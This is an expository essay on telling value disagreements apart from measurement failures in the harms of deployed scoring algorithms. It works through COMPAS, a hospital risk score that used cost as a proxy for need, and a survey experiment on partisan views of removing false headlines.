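# Telling value disagreement apart from measurement failure in deployed AI harms

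## Goals, proxies and the causes of harm

Lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and social media companies use AI systems to score people, or what people write, and then act on the scores. This sometimes causes harm, which can stem from a measurement failure or a value disagreement. In a measurement failure, the company that runs the system and the people its decisions affect agree on what it should achieve, but the system measures that badly. In a value disagreement, they disagree about what it should achieve, so better measurement won't resolve the dispute. The two look much alike from outside, but a measurement failure needs better data or a better formula, while a value disagreement needs a legitimate way to decide whose aim prevails.

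Two complaints about American software, both discussed in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), show the difference between value disagreement and measurement failure. Health-care providers used one program to choose patients for extra care, and it passed over Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it chose. Courts used the other, a risk score called COMPAS, which wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Either complaint could be stated as "the score is unfair to Black people."

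The health-care program predicted what each patient would cost and used that as a stand-in for need. Black patients had poorer access to care than other patients with the same needs, so providers had spent less on them and their predicted costs were lower. Anyone who wants the places to go to the neediest patients can accept the fix of predicting something closer to health.

The same repair does not work on the court's score. Journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues called COMPAS unfair because its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the score was fair because Black and white defendants who were rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Several papers have since proved that a score like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. A more accurate record of who reoffended would not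 end the argument unless it showed that the rates were equal.

### From a goal to a recorded number

Nobody can observe need or risk directly, so a deployer has to get from a goal to a number in stages. The goal might be to give extra care to the patients who will benefit most. To meet it, the system has to track a construct, something it cannot observe, which in this case is need for care. An operationalization is the rule that turns the construct into something people can record and compute. It usually relies on a proxy, an observable quantity that takes the construct's place, as cost did for need. The last stage is the recorded data, such as bills, arrests or test scores.

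Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, argue for an early stage called systematization, in which someone turns the loose "background" concept into a precise definition before anyone builds an instrument. Operationalization comes next, then application to actual cases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on testing AI models by attacking them, uses the same three steps. According to Nguyen and colleagues, machine learning researchers often skip the first step and go straight from a word like "toxicity" to a classifier or a scoring rubric. The definition then exists only inside the instrument, where few people have the expertise to examine it, so a dispute about aims can look like a technical one.

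Value disagreement arises at the start of this path, when people choose the goal or decide what the construct means. The parties disagree about values if they would still want different decisions even if they all knew every relevant fact.

Measurement failure arises after the goal is set, in the operationalization or the data. The parties share an understanding of the goal, but the quantity the system uses does not track it well enough. The British benefits system Universal Credit is a clear example, which Jacobs and Wallach take from a Human Rights Watch report. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window that opened when the person filed the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so got less benefit. People who disagree about how generous benefits should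 be can still agree that this person earns £1,000 a month.

Factual disagreements and enforcement failures also cause harms, which people easily mistake for the results of value disagreement or measurement failure. In a factual disagreement, the parties want the same thing but believe different things about the case. Two moderators may both want to remove death threats but disagree about whether a particular message is a threat or a joke between friends. The dispute arises when they apply the rule, and more information about the sender and recipient could settle it. An enforcement failure comes later, when the deployer has a stated goal and could measure it well enough to act on, but does not pursue it. For example, a platform might ban a kind of post and have staff who recognize it on sight, but leave it up because removal costs money. A better classifier or a debate about the rule would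 not help in that case.

A single harm can have several causes. COMPAS defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years," so its data include false arrests and miss crimes that led to no arrest. The value disagreement over its errors therefore also involves a measurement failure.

### Four forms of measurement failure

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, gives the textbook division of measurement errors into systematic and random. Deployed systems add two more problems, one from how they collect outcomes and the other from how people respond to being scored.

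Random noise is the easiest to describe. Jacobs and Wallach begin with a ruler. Each reading of a person's height equals the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where n numbers the readings. If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings converges on h. A noisy measure lacks reliability, the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone measures the same thing again. Their example from practice is Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A "value-added" model, which infers a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores, gave Clifford 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers do change, and a shift in a score can reflect a real shift in the construct, but hardly one of that size. Averaging over years would steady the number. It would do nothing for a teacher whom the district had dismissed after the first.

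Averaging does not correct a biased proxy. If the errors have a nonzero mean b, the mean of many readings converges on h + b, and more data only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The bias often differs between groups. Toma and colleagues, whom Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but that men do it more often and by more. Such bias reduces a measure's validity, the degree to which it captures the construct its makers say it captures. Using cost as a proxy for need is an example of this problem.

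Bias is harder to detect than noise because repeating the measurement will not reveal it, and two measures that share a bias can agree with each other. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree well with other scores that also use arrests in place of crimes. A gap between groups does not prove bias by itself either. One widely used value-added model consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white and poorer students. Jacobs and Wallach allow that better teachers may have avoided those schools, but think it far more likely that the scores reflect existing inequalities. Their judgment is plausible, but confirming it takes evidence from outside the scores.

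The third form is missing outcomes. Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay. The lender's books show that 95 percent of its loans were repaid, but they have no outcomes for the other 400 applicants, of whom 300 might have repaid. Researchers call such data selective labels because the record has outcomes only for people whom the system or its predecessors accepted, so nobody sees the mistaken rejections. The lender can estimate P(repay | x, accepted), the probability that an accepted applicant with characteristics x repays, but it needs P(repay | x), the probability for any applicant with those characteristics. The two can differ when earlier loan officers relied on something they didn't record, such as an impression from an interview, so the estimate may be wrong even if every entry in the books is correct.

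A measure can also work well at launch and get worse once people have something to gain from a high score. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in the 1970s, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities start steering by it. School districts, for example, used value-added scores to allocate resources and to decide which teachers kept their jobs. In response, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test, so rising test scores became weaker evidence about teaching than before. A validation study done before deployment cannot rule this out, because the people in it had no reason to game the measure.

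These forms overlap. If the developers of Universal Credit had moved the one-month window and measured the same person's income again, the result would have changed, exposing the fault. That makes it look like a reliability problem. But the error most affected people with irregular pay, as a bias would.

### When a dispute about measurement is a dispute about values

Calling a harm a measurement failure assumes that the parties agree on what the measure should capture. Jacobs and Wallach base their central claim on this condition. They distinguish disagreements about how to measure a shared understanding of a construct from disagreements about how to understand the construct itself. The first kind concerns the assumptions used to turn the idea into mathematics, and only the second kind, they say, is a debate about values.

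Socioeconomic status provides an example of the first kind. One analyst measures it by income alone, and another adds wealth, education and occupation. If both use the term to mean a person's social and economic position relative to others, a wealthy artist with a low income counts against the income-only measure by a standard the first analyst accepts.

Fairness is different because it is an essentially contested concept, meaning that people persistently disagree about what it properly means. Some computer scientists require similar treatment for similar people (individual fairness), others require it for groups (group fairness), and both have formulas for what they require. A program can satisfy a group formula and still treat a particular person badly. Whether that counts against the program depends on how much weight individual experience should have, which data can't settle. Jacobs and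 Wallach read the COMPAS argument the same way. They worry that when experts conduct such a debate in formulas, the people whom the system affects most can no longer follow it or take part.

In a footnote, the two authors add that values play a role in measurement too. This follows from their view that validity is always a matter of degree, because somebody has to decide how much error is tolerable and whose errors count most. So the distinction concerns what the parties are arguing about and does not make measurement neutral. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) goes further and treats every claim of validity as a claim about what matters. This objection could eliminate the distinction.

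A more practical difficulty is telling whether two people share an understanding at all. Jacobs and Wallach concede that "patient benefit" has several possible meanings even in the health-care program, which looks like the easy case. They set the matter aside because most such programs state which meaning they use, namely that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But a doctor might want the places to go to the patients whose condition the extra care could improve most, who may not be the sickest. That doctor would object to selecting patients by need even if need were measured perfectly. Part of the objection is empirical, since a trial could check whether the sickest patients gain the most, and the rest is a choice about what to count as a benefit.

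Nguyen and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between conceptual debates about what a concept covers and operational debates about whether an instrument captures it. They tried holding a conceptual debate without an operational one. Their concept was erasure, roughly speech that denies a social group's existence, suffering or distinct needs. In six workshops, 23 participants examined an existing definition by giving their own definitions, labeling examples and arguing over hard cases. They largely agreed with the existing definition but found gaps and places where the boundary was unclear. So people can debate a concept before anyone builds a classifier for it. The study is small, though, and because the researchers built no instrument, they couldn't test whether settling the concept first leads to better measurements.

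### An older grid for choosing how to decide

The problem is an old one in organization theory. In 1959 James Thompson and Arthur Tuden published a grid that matches kinds of decision to ways of deciding. Granlund and Teittinen (2022), in *Accounting Information Systems and Decision Making*, describe its axes as uncertainty about objectives and uncertainty about cause and effect. When several parties must decide together, the axes represent whether they agree on what they want and on what would achieve it. In 1980 Burchell and colleagues applied the grid to describe how organizations use accounting figures in each cell.

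| Objectives | Cause and effect | Way of deciding | Role of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Agreed | Computation | Answer machine |
| Agreed | Uncertain or disputed | Judgment | Learning machine |
| Disputed | Agreed | Compromise | Ammunition machine |
| Disputed | Uncertain or disputed | Inspiration | Rationalization machine |

In the first row, a program can work out the answer. In the second, people rely on experience and try out what-if models. When objectives are disputed, the decision becomes political, and each side uses the figures to persuade the others. When cause and effect are also in doubt, someone with a vision tends to prevail, and people use the figures to justify the choice.

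The third row describes the COMPAS argument rather well, because each side had its own statistic and more statistics would have given both sides more evidence to cite. Granlund and Teittinen place bank lending in the first row because the software takes in a borrower's details and returns a risk assessment and an interest rate. That placement is right only if everyone agrees on what a lender should aim for and the lender knows how those details relate to repayment.

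The grid fits the causes of AI harm imperfectly, because measurement failure can occur in its first row, where computation is the recommended way to decide. A hospital may know exactly what it wants, and that extra care helps sick patients, and still be unable to tell who is sick.

Hoppe (2018), in *Rules-of-thumb for problem-structuring policy design*, offers a similar grid for public policy, which classifies problems by how certain the available knowledge is and how contentious the norms and values are. Hoppe also warns that officials often define a problem too neatly, which excludes solutions other people take seriously and leads officials to solve the wrong problem. Hoppe advises them to treat every problem as unstructured at first. Companies that deploy AI probably tend to make the same mistake, since replacing a proxy is easier than reopening the question of what a product is for. But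 a company with a bad proxy can also avoid fixing it by arguing that fairness means different things to different people.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, separate the question of which values a system should follow from the question of how to make it follow them. The philosopher Travis LaCroix prefers to divide the problem along three axes. Value disagreement belongs to the first question. Measurement failure is only part of the second, because a system trained on a flawless measure can still learn to pursue something else. Enforcement failure fits under neither, because the deployer has already chosen the values and has the means to act on them.

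## Tests for finding the cause, worked on a health-care algorithm

No field has a standard procedure for telling a value disagreement from a measurement failure. The five tests here combine methods from several fields, including psychological measurement, survey experiments, statistics and American discrimination law.

1. Full knowledge: suppose that all the parties knew every relevant fact, and ask whether they would still want different decisions.
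2. Replacement: swap the proxy for a better measure of the same construct and see whether the harm shrinks.
3. Repetition: measure the same thing twice and compare the results.
4. Fixed facts: give people the same facts in an experiment and see whether they still disagree.
5. Unused measure: check whether the deployer had an adequate measure and did not use it.

Asking whether people would still disagree if they knew all the facts, and if those facts stayed fixed, can reveal a value disagreement. Replacing the measure or repeating the measurement can reveal a measurement failure. If a measure was available but nobody used it, that suggests an enforcement failure. Each test can give the wrong answer, so it helps to run more than one.

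### The hospital's risk score

The health-care program that passed over sick Black patients is a good case for these tests because researchers had data that outsiders rarely get. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial risk score used at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year. The hospital used the score to help select patients for a program that gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary-care appointments. A score above the 97th percentile marked a patient for automatic enrollment. If the score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received information about the case and a prompt to consider enrollment.

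The algorithm's inputs were a year of insurance claims, with age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Its output was a prediction of total medical spending in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If R is the score and H is a patient's later health, a score without bias of this kind satisfies

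E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

so that patients with equal scores are equally sick on average, whatever their race.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers compared costs instead of health. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The algorithm predicted spending well for both groups, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower spending: poorer patients have trouble reaching care even with insurance, and Black patients often trust doctors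 less or get worse treatment from them.

The researchers simulated a score with no health gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients marked for automatic enrollment from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The paper's abstract gives these figures as the effect of remedying the disparity, but they come from the simulated swaps, and no retrained algorithm came close to 46.5 percent.

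### Would full knowledge end the dispute?

In the full-knowledge test, the tester lists the parties, imagines that each knows everything relevant about every patient, and works out which patients each would choose. Different choices suggest a disagreement about values, while identical choices suggest a dispute about measurement or facts.

Nobody can run this test, so the tester has to guess what each party would want, and a company's stated goal may not be its real one. Supposing that everyone knows everything also removes the uncertainty that some disputes are about. In the COMPAS case, for example, no one can know who will reoffend.

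The stated goal at the hospital was to find patients with complex health needs. If the hospital, the manufacturer and the patients had known exactly how sick everyone was, they would presumably have agreed that a patient with five serious conditions should come before one with three. The manufacturer's conduct supports this. When the researchers contacted it, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, found the same problem and began working with them on a fix. A company that had wanted to find the costliest patients would have had less reason to do this, although the prospect of bad publicity may also have motivated the manufacturer.

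The program was also partly meant to save money, which makes the cause harder to identify. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, reanalyzed data from the same study. They looked for a rule that would fill the same 3 percent of places with sicker patients of both races and also narrow the difference between the races, and they easily found one. In the first of seven random splits of the data, the average number of conditions rose from 6.33 to 7.44 among the Black patients chosen and from 5.14 to 7.35 among the white patients. But when they judged accuracy by how much the chosen patients would cost, they could not show that any rule improved both accuracy and fairness, though their search may have missed one. A hospital that wanted to enroll its costliest patients might therefore have to accept less costly ones to narrow the racial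 difference, and its disagreement with critics would then be about values.

But few hospitals can want that, even if they care only about money. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. A hospital trying to cut costs should therefore look for patients with avoidable emergency visits and hospital stays, and total cost is a poor proxy for those too.

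### Replacing the proxy

For the replacement test, the tester changes the proxy and nothing else. If the harm shrinks, the old proxy caused at least part of it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients with the same kinds of inputs, still leaving out race, and varied only the outcome that each model predicted. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. These were the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

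| Outcome predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The three models differed much less in how well they found costly or sick patients, so a developer who compared only their overall accuracy could have missed this change.

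The repair with the manufacturer worked in the same way. In the manufacturer's data on 3,695,943 patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the model's design and its other inputs, but trained it to predict an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Keeping the proxy and relying on doctors to catch its mistakes helped much less. After doctors reviewed the scores, Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from each score level, at the rate doctors enrolled them, would have made that share 18.3 percent. Picking those with the most predicted illness from each level would have made it 26.9 percent.

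But a smaller harm does not prove the new measure is better. The hospital could have narrowed the gap by adding points to every Black patient's score, without learning anything more about who was sick. The parties therefore need to agree that the replacement is a better measure before they see who gains from it. They also need to check that it measures the same construct. For someone who wants to help the sickest, avoidable cost is still the wrong target, even though switching to it from total cost may look like a technical improvement.

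A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health. It treats a mild condition the same as a severe one, and it may miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. Those unrecorded illnesses could hide the needs of the same people whom the cost proxy missed. The blood tests and blood-pressure readings help with severity, because they also showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores, but patients have to get to a clinic for those too.

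### How to judge whether a measure is better

Researchers who study measurement distinguish several kinds of validity, and the replacement test relies on most of them. Content validity is the degree to which a measure covers the whole construct and leaves out everything else. Cost fails this standard as a measure of need, because it reflects a patient's access to care as well as the patient's health. A clear definition of need is enough to show this without any data.

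Convergent validity is how well a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Cost would probably have passed this test, since sicker patients do cost more on average. But a high correlation across all patients can hide a large error for one group. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) also mentions the danger that the measures share a bias.

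A measure has discriminant validity if it does not track things it should not. Some correlation is acceptable when the two things are related, as race and illness are in the United States. Jacobs and Wallach cite as evidence against the algorithm that only 18 percent of the patients it selected were Black. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample and so were already overrepresented in the program. Judging the 18 percent share too low requires knowing how much sicker the Black patients were.

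Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. The tester chooses one or more outcomes that the score may reasonably predict, such as grades or later employment for applicants to a university program, and one that it should not predict, such as race. After adjusting the score separately to each outcome, the tester measures how badly it predicts each of them. The score passes if

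E[error on the forbidden outcome] > E[error on each permitted outcome]

and the data are strong enough to rule out chance. In an admissions example, Coston could establish this for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive, because the test can miss a difference that exists. A pass has limits too. At the hospital, the average Black patient scored at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th, so the score was probably a poor guide to a patient's race. It might well have passed with race as the forbidden outcome, and it would still have underrated the needs of Black patients.

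Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts other things that the construct ought to affect. Coston and colleagues give the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Its evaluators found that children with high scores were also more likely to end up in an emergency room or hospital with an injury, and argued that removal is therefore a reasonable proxy for harm. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly compared scores with later illness, but separately by race. Without the split by race, the score would have looked fine, because patients with higher scores were sicker in both groups.

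Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Jacobs and Wallach take the idea from the educational psychologist Samuel Messick, and argue that people should not use a measure if it would compromise values they want to uphold. This kind of validity is harder to use as a test of measurement alone, because a tester who calls a score invalid for its bad effects has already decided which effects are bad, and the parties may disagree about that.

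Coston and colleagues argue that validity comes before questions about values such as fairness, because it is hard to tell whether a system fits people's values when nobody knows what it predicts. This is a good reason to repair a proxy before arguing about who deserves a place. But the parties cannot put off every question about values, because until someone chooses the construct, there is nothing to compare the measure with.

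### Measuring twice

In the repetition test, the tester scores the same person again when nothing relevant has changed. A large difference between the scores suggests random noise. To test human raters, the tester can ask them to label the same example again on another day.

As with the teachers' scores, a difference may reflect a real change in the person, and the test cannot detect bias. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with California's records of self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars had to report how often the automated system disengaged. Two clerks could count the reports and get the same total, but that total would not show which company's cars were safer, because the companies drove different routes in different conditions.

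Noise could explain part of the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score at the hospital. Black patients had 1.9 active conditions on average and white patients 1.2. When a score is noisy, a patient's true health tends to be closer to the group's average than the score suggests, so the sicker group will be sicker at any given score. But if noise were the only cause, and spending tracked illness equally well in both groups, Black patients should also have cost more than white patients with the same score, by about as much as they were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores they had 26 percent more conditions, but in the top 5 percent they cost only about 4 percent more. Bias must therefore account for much of the gap, because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

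### Holding the facts fixed

The fixed-facts test replaces the guesswork of the full-knowledge test with an experiment. The researcher gives participants the same facts, checks that they accept them, and asks what should be done. If they still disagree, the disagreement probably comes from values. One experiment on false news headlines tested whether people who agreed that a headline was false also agreed on whether to remove it.

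For the hospital, a researcher could describe two patients competing for one place in the program. One has seven chronic conditions, and the program would prevent one hospital stay. The other has two chronic conditions, and the program would prevent three stays. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, cite a study that posed a similar choice, asking people who make decisions about housing aid whether to put first the more vulnerable homeless households or those who would make the best use of intensive help.

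Participants may not believe what the researcher tells them, or may fill in details of their own. Someone who chooses the sicker patient may suspect that the program would help that person more than the description says. That would be a factual disagreement, even though it looks like one about values. Participants also may not want the same things as the people in the dispute.

### Looking for a measure that went unused

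The last test is to list the data and methods the deployer had at the time and ask whether any of them would have measured the stated goal well enough. If one would have, the tester then tries to find out why the deployer did not use it. Complaints, internal reports and earlier tests can show whether the deployer knew about the problem.

Auerbach and colleagues summarize a similar test in American disparate impact law. A complainant first shows that a practice burdens a protected group more than others. The organization can then defend the practice as necessary for a legitimate purpose. Even if that defense succeeds, the practice is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The complainant does not have to show that the organization ignored the alternative on purpose. But the existence of an alternative is not enough to establish an enforcement failure, because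 a deployer honestly trying to measure its goal may still choose the wrong method, and hindsight can make that choice look worse than it was.

The hospital's case shows that value disagreement and measurement failure can be hard to tell apart. The algorithm's makers had patients' diagnoses, which were among its inputs. Researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

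The makers could have done better even while still predicting cost. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all 150 available inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year.

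It seems odd that a model could improve by losing information, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove when this happens. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs that stay in the model, and Z an input that the developer might drop. If the model is linear in Z, dropping Z improves its predictions of Y when

E[Cov(Z, Y′ | X)] > 0 and E[Cov(Z, Y | X)] ≤ 0

or when both signs are reversed. In words, among people who are alike in other respects, Z goes up with the proxy but not with what the developer cares about. Past spending may behave like this. Of two patients with the same diagnoses, the one who cost more last year will probably cost more next year, but the reason may be better access to doctors.

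Better options existed, but the evidence does not suggest that the manufacturer knew its score missed sick patients and left it that way. Predicting cost was the industry norm, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this sort of bias is harder to detect than others. Ignorance is a weaker excuse now, and a company that knows about the gap, says it wants to find the sickest patients and still predicts total cost would be committing an enforcement failure.

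### The sickest patients or those who would benefit most

By these tests, the case is close to a pure measurement failure. The parties shared a goal, changing the prediction target removed most of the gap, and even a hospital that wanted only to save money had reason to change the proxy. But the fix still relied on the assumption that the neediest patients would benefit most. If that is false, someone has to choose whether to prioritize the neediest patients or those the program would help most.

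Sharma and Wilder tested this kind of assumption with five randomized trials of grants to very poor Indian families, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people who were worse off to begin with gained more on average, but individual results varied widely. The researchers then gave their models part of the outcome data in advance, to simulate accurate knowledge of who would benefit. With this information, choosing people by benefit did much better than choosing them by risk, usually even by the standards of a policymaker who gives extra weight to the worst off.

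This suggests that some of the people who want to treat the sickest first would change their minds if they knew who would benefit, because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that the sickest gain the most. Others would not, and no trial could settle the disagreement with them, because their reason doesn't depend on who gains the most. According to *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024), people often think that helping those in great need is worthwhile in itself, even if others would benefit more.

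Hospitals also have a practical reason to choose patients by need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that benefit is much harder to estimate than risk. A patient's benefit is Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the program minus the outcome without it, and nobody can observe both for the same person. In most of the trials that Sharma and Wilder used, the data were not good enough to predict who would benefit. A hospital that wants to choose by benefit could therefore do better, for now, by choosing the sickest patients.

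The choice can greatly change who gets help. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, studied 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while the other switched to ranking them by how much the program was likely to reduce that risk. When the researchers ranked the same patients both ways, only 20.4 percent of the top third overlapped. Ranking by risk favored people with several chronic conditions, while ranking by benefit favored those with newer diagnoses and problems such as an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug.

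The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the 187.5 expected. There are reasons to doubt such a large effect. The study did not assign clinics at random, and all but one of its researchers work for Waymark, the company that runs the program and could profit from the new ranking. Staff also engaged only about 31 percent of the patients. The study reports 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months among those patients, which would account for only about 64 of the 92.4, so something besides the ranking may have differed between the clinics. These doubts don't affect the low overlap, which is enough to show that hospitals cannot treat the two aims as interchangeable.

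### Splitting a harm into two parts

People who agree on whom to help first may still disagree about how many people to help. An invented example shows how to separate this disagreement from the measurement failure. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and everyone agrees that 160 of them, 80 Black and 80 white, need extra care equally badly. The hospital has 100 places in its extra-care program and fills them by predicted cost. The places go to 25 of the Black patients in need, 45 of the white patients in need and 30 people who do not need the program. The hospital has missed 90 patients in need, 55 Black and 35 white.

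With a perfect measure of need, all 100 places would go to people who need them. The hospital would still miss 60 of the 160 people in need, about 30 from each group if it drew lots among them. Better measurement would remove 30 of the 90 misses, 25 of them among Black patients, and would close the racial gap. The other 60 misses come from where the hospital set its cutoff.

For any number of places k, the split is

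missed with cost = (missed with cost − missed with a perfect measure) + missed with a perfect measure

The part in parentheses is the measurement failure. The last term depends on the cutoff, which is a choice about how much to spend on these patients rather than on everything else. The table shows the split for three program sizes, assuming selecting by cost score would include 18 of the patients in need with 20 places and 100 with 160 places.

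| Places | Missed with cost | Missed with a perfect measure | Removed by better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 142 | 140 | 2 |
| 100 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 160 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Two people could accept every number here and still disagree about whether the hospital should pay for 160 places. Nobody has a perfect measure, so a tester would compare the current proxy with the best one available and treat the improvement as the minimum a perfect measure would bring.

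The hospital uses the same cost score in all three rows, but the share of the harm that better measurement would remove rises from about 1 percent to 100 percent. An auditor who blames a third of the harm on bad measurement is right only for a program with 100 places. If the hospital cut the program to 20 places, nearly all of the harm would seem to come from the shortage of places, even though the score would be no better.

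## Removing false headlines when people agree they are false

A better proxy removed most of the harm at the hospital, but better measurement would not end some disputes over content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform removes, labels or leaves up. American Democrats and Republicans disagree about how much false news platforms should take down. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) ran a fixed-facts test in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* and found that most of this disagreement remained among people who accepted that a headline was false. So the usual explanation, that the two sides disagree about what is false, does not account for most of it.

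They considered three possible causes. With a "fact gap," partisans believe different things, and each side tends to accept falsehoods that suit it. With "party promotion," people want to keep misinformation that helps their own party and remove misinformation that hurts it, whether or not they believe it. With a "preference gap," the parties differ over whether platforms should remove misinformation at all, whichever party it helps. A fact gap is a factual disagreement, and a preference gap is a value disagreement. Party promotion also comes from what people want, but they want their side to win, so they would reject any rule that treated both parties alike.

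### The experiment

In the summer of 2021 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,120 American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The researchers had taken 18 false political headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes, nine favoring each party. One claimed that President Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Each respondent saw one headline favoring their own party and one favoring the other, in random order. Each headline came with a notice that outside fact-checkers had established it was false. Respondents then answered questions about removing the headline, reporting it, and whether removing it would be censorship.

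The notice was meant to close the fact gap. Comparing a party's answers about friendly and hostile headlines then reveals party promotion, and the remaining difference between the parties is the preference gap. The researchers estimated both with one equation:

Y = γ_D·D + γ_R·R + β_D·(D × H_D) + β_R·(R × H_R) + ε

Y is 1 if the respondent wants the headline removed and 0 if not. D and R mark the respondent's party, H_D and H_R mark the party the headline favors, and ε is the error. The preference gap is γ_D − γ_R, and the two β terms measure party promotion.

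| Probability that a respondent would | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Want the headline removed | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Report it as harmful | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Call its removal censorship | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Only Democrats favored their own side. Their support for removal was 0.75 when a headline helped Republicans and 0.64 when it helped Democrats, while Republicans' support was about 0.34 either way. But even for headlines that helped their own party, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want removal.

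### Respondents who still believed the headlines

Despite the notice, respondents rated 20.32 percent of the headlines as somewhat or very accurate, and they were more likely to do so when a headline favored their party. Democrats rated 25 percent of the pro-Democratic headlines as accurate and 11 percent of the pro-Republican ones, while Republicans rated 32 percent of the pro-Republican headlines as accurate and 21 percent of the pro-Democratic ones. Someone who thinks a headline is true has a reason to leave it up, so part of the apparent preference gap could come from disagreement about which headlines are true.

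Differences in belief seem to explain only a small part of the 35-point gap between the parties in support for removal. Averaged over both kinds of headline, Democrats accepted 18 percent as accurate and Republicans 26.5 percent. Even if believing a headline turned every supporter of removal into an opponent, that difference could explain only 8.5 points of the gap. This calculation treats belief as all or nothing, though, and Republicans who rated a headline inaccurate may have been less sure than Democrats who did the same.

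Appel and colleagues tried three other ways to deal with the problem. They first kept only answers from people who had rated the headline inaccurate. The preference gap stayed the same, and party promotion among Democrats shrank slightly. These respondents resembled the rest of their parties in age, gender, income and education, but they may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as trust in fact-checkers.

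The researchers then looked only at eight headlines that both parties, on average, rated about equally inaccurate. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want them removed. But eight headlines are too few to represent political misinformation in general, and some individuals may have believed a headline even though the party averages were similar.

The last method was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. When a headline favored their own party, Democrats' support for removal fell by 10.3 points. About 6.5 of those points passed through their belief that the headline was accurate, so more than half of this party promotion was a fact gap. Very little of the preference gap passed through belief. These estimates are valid only if nothing unmeasured affects both how accurate a headline seems and whether people want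 it removed. Distrust of fact-checkers could easily affect both, but the researchers calculated that the preference gap would remain even if such an influence were very large.

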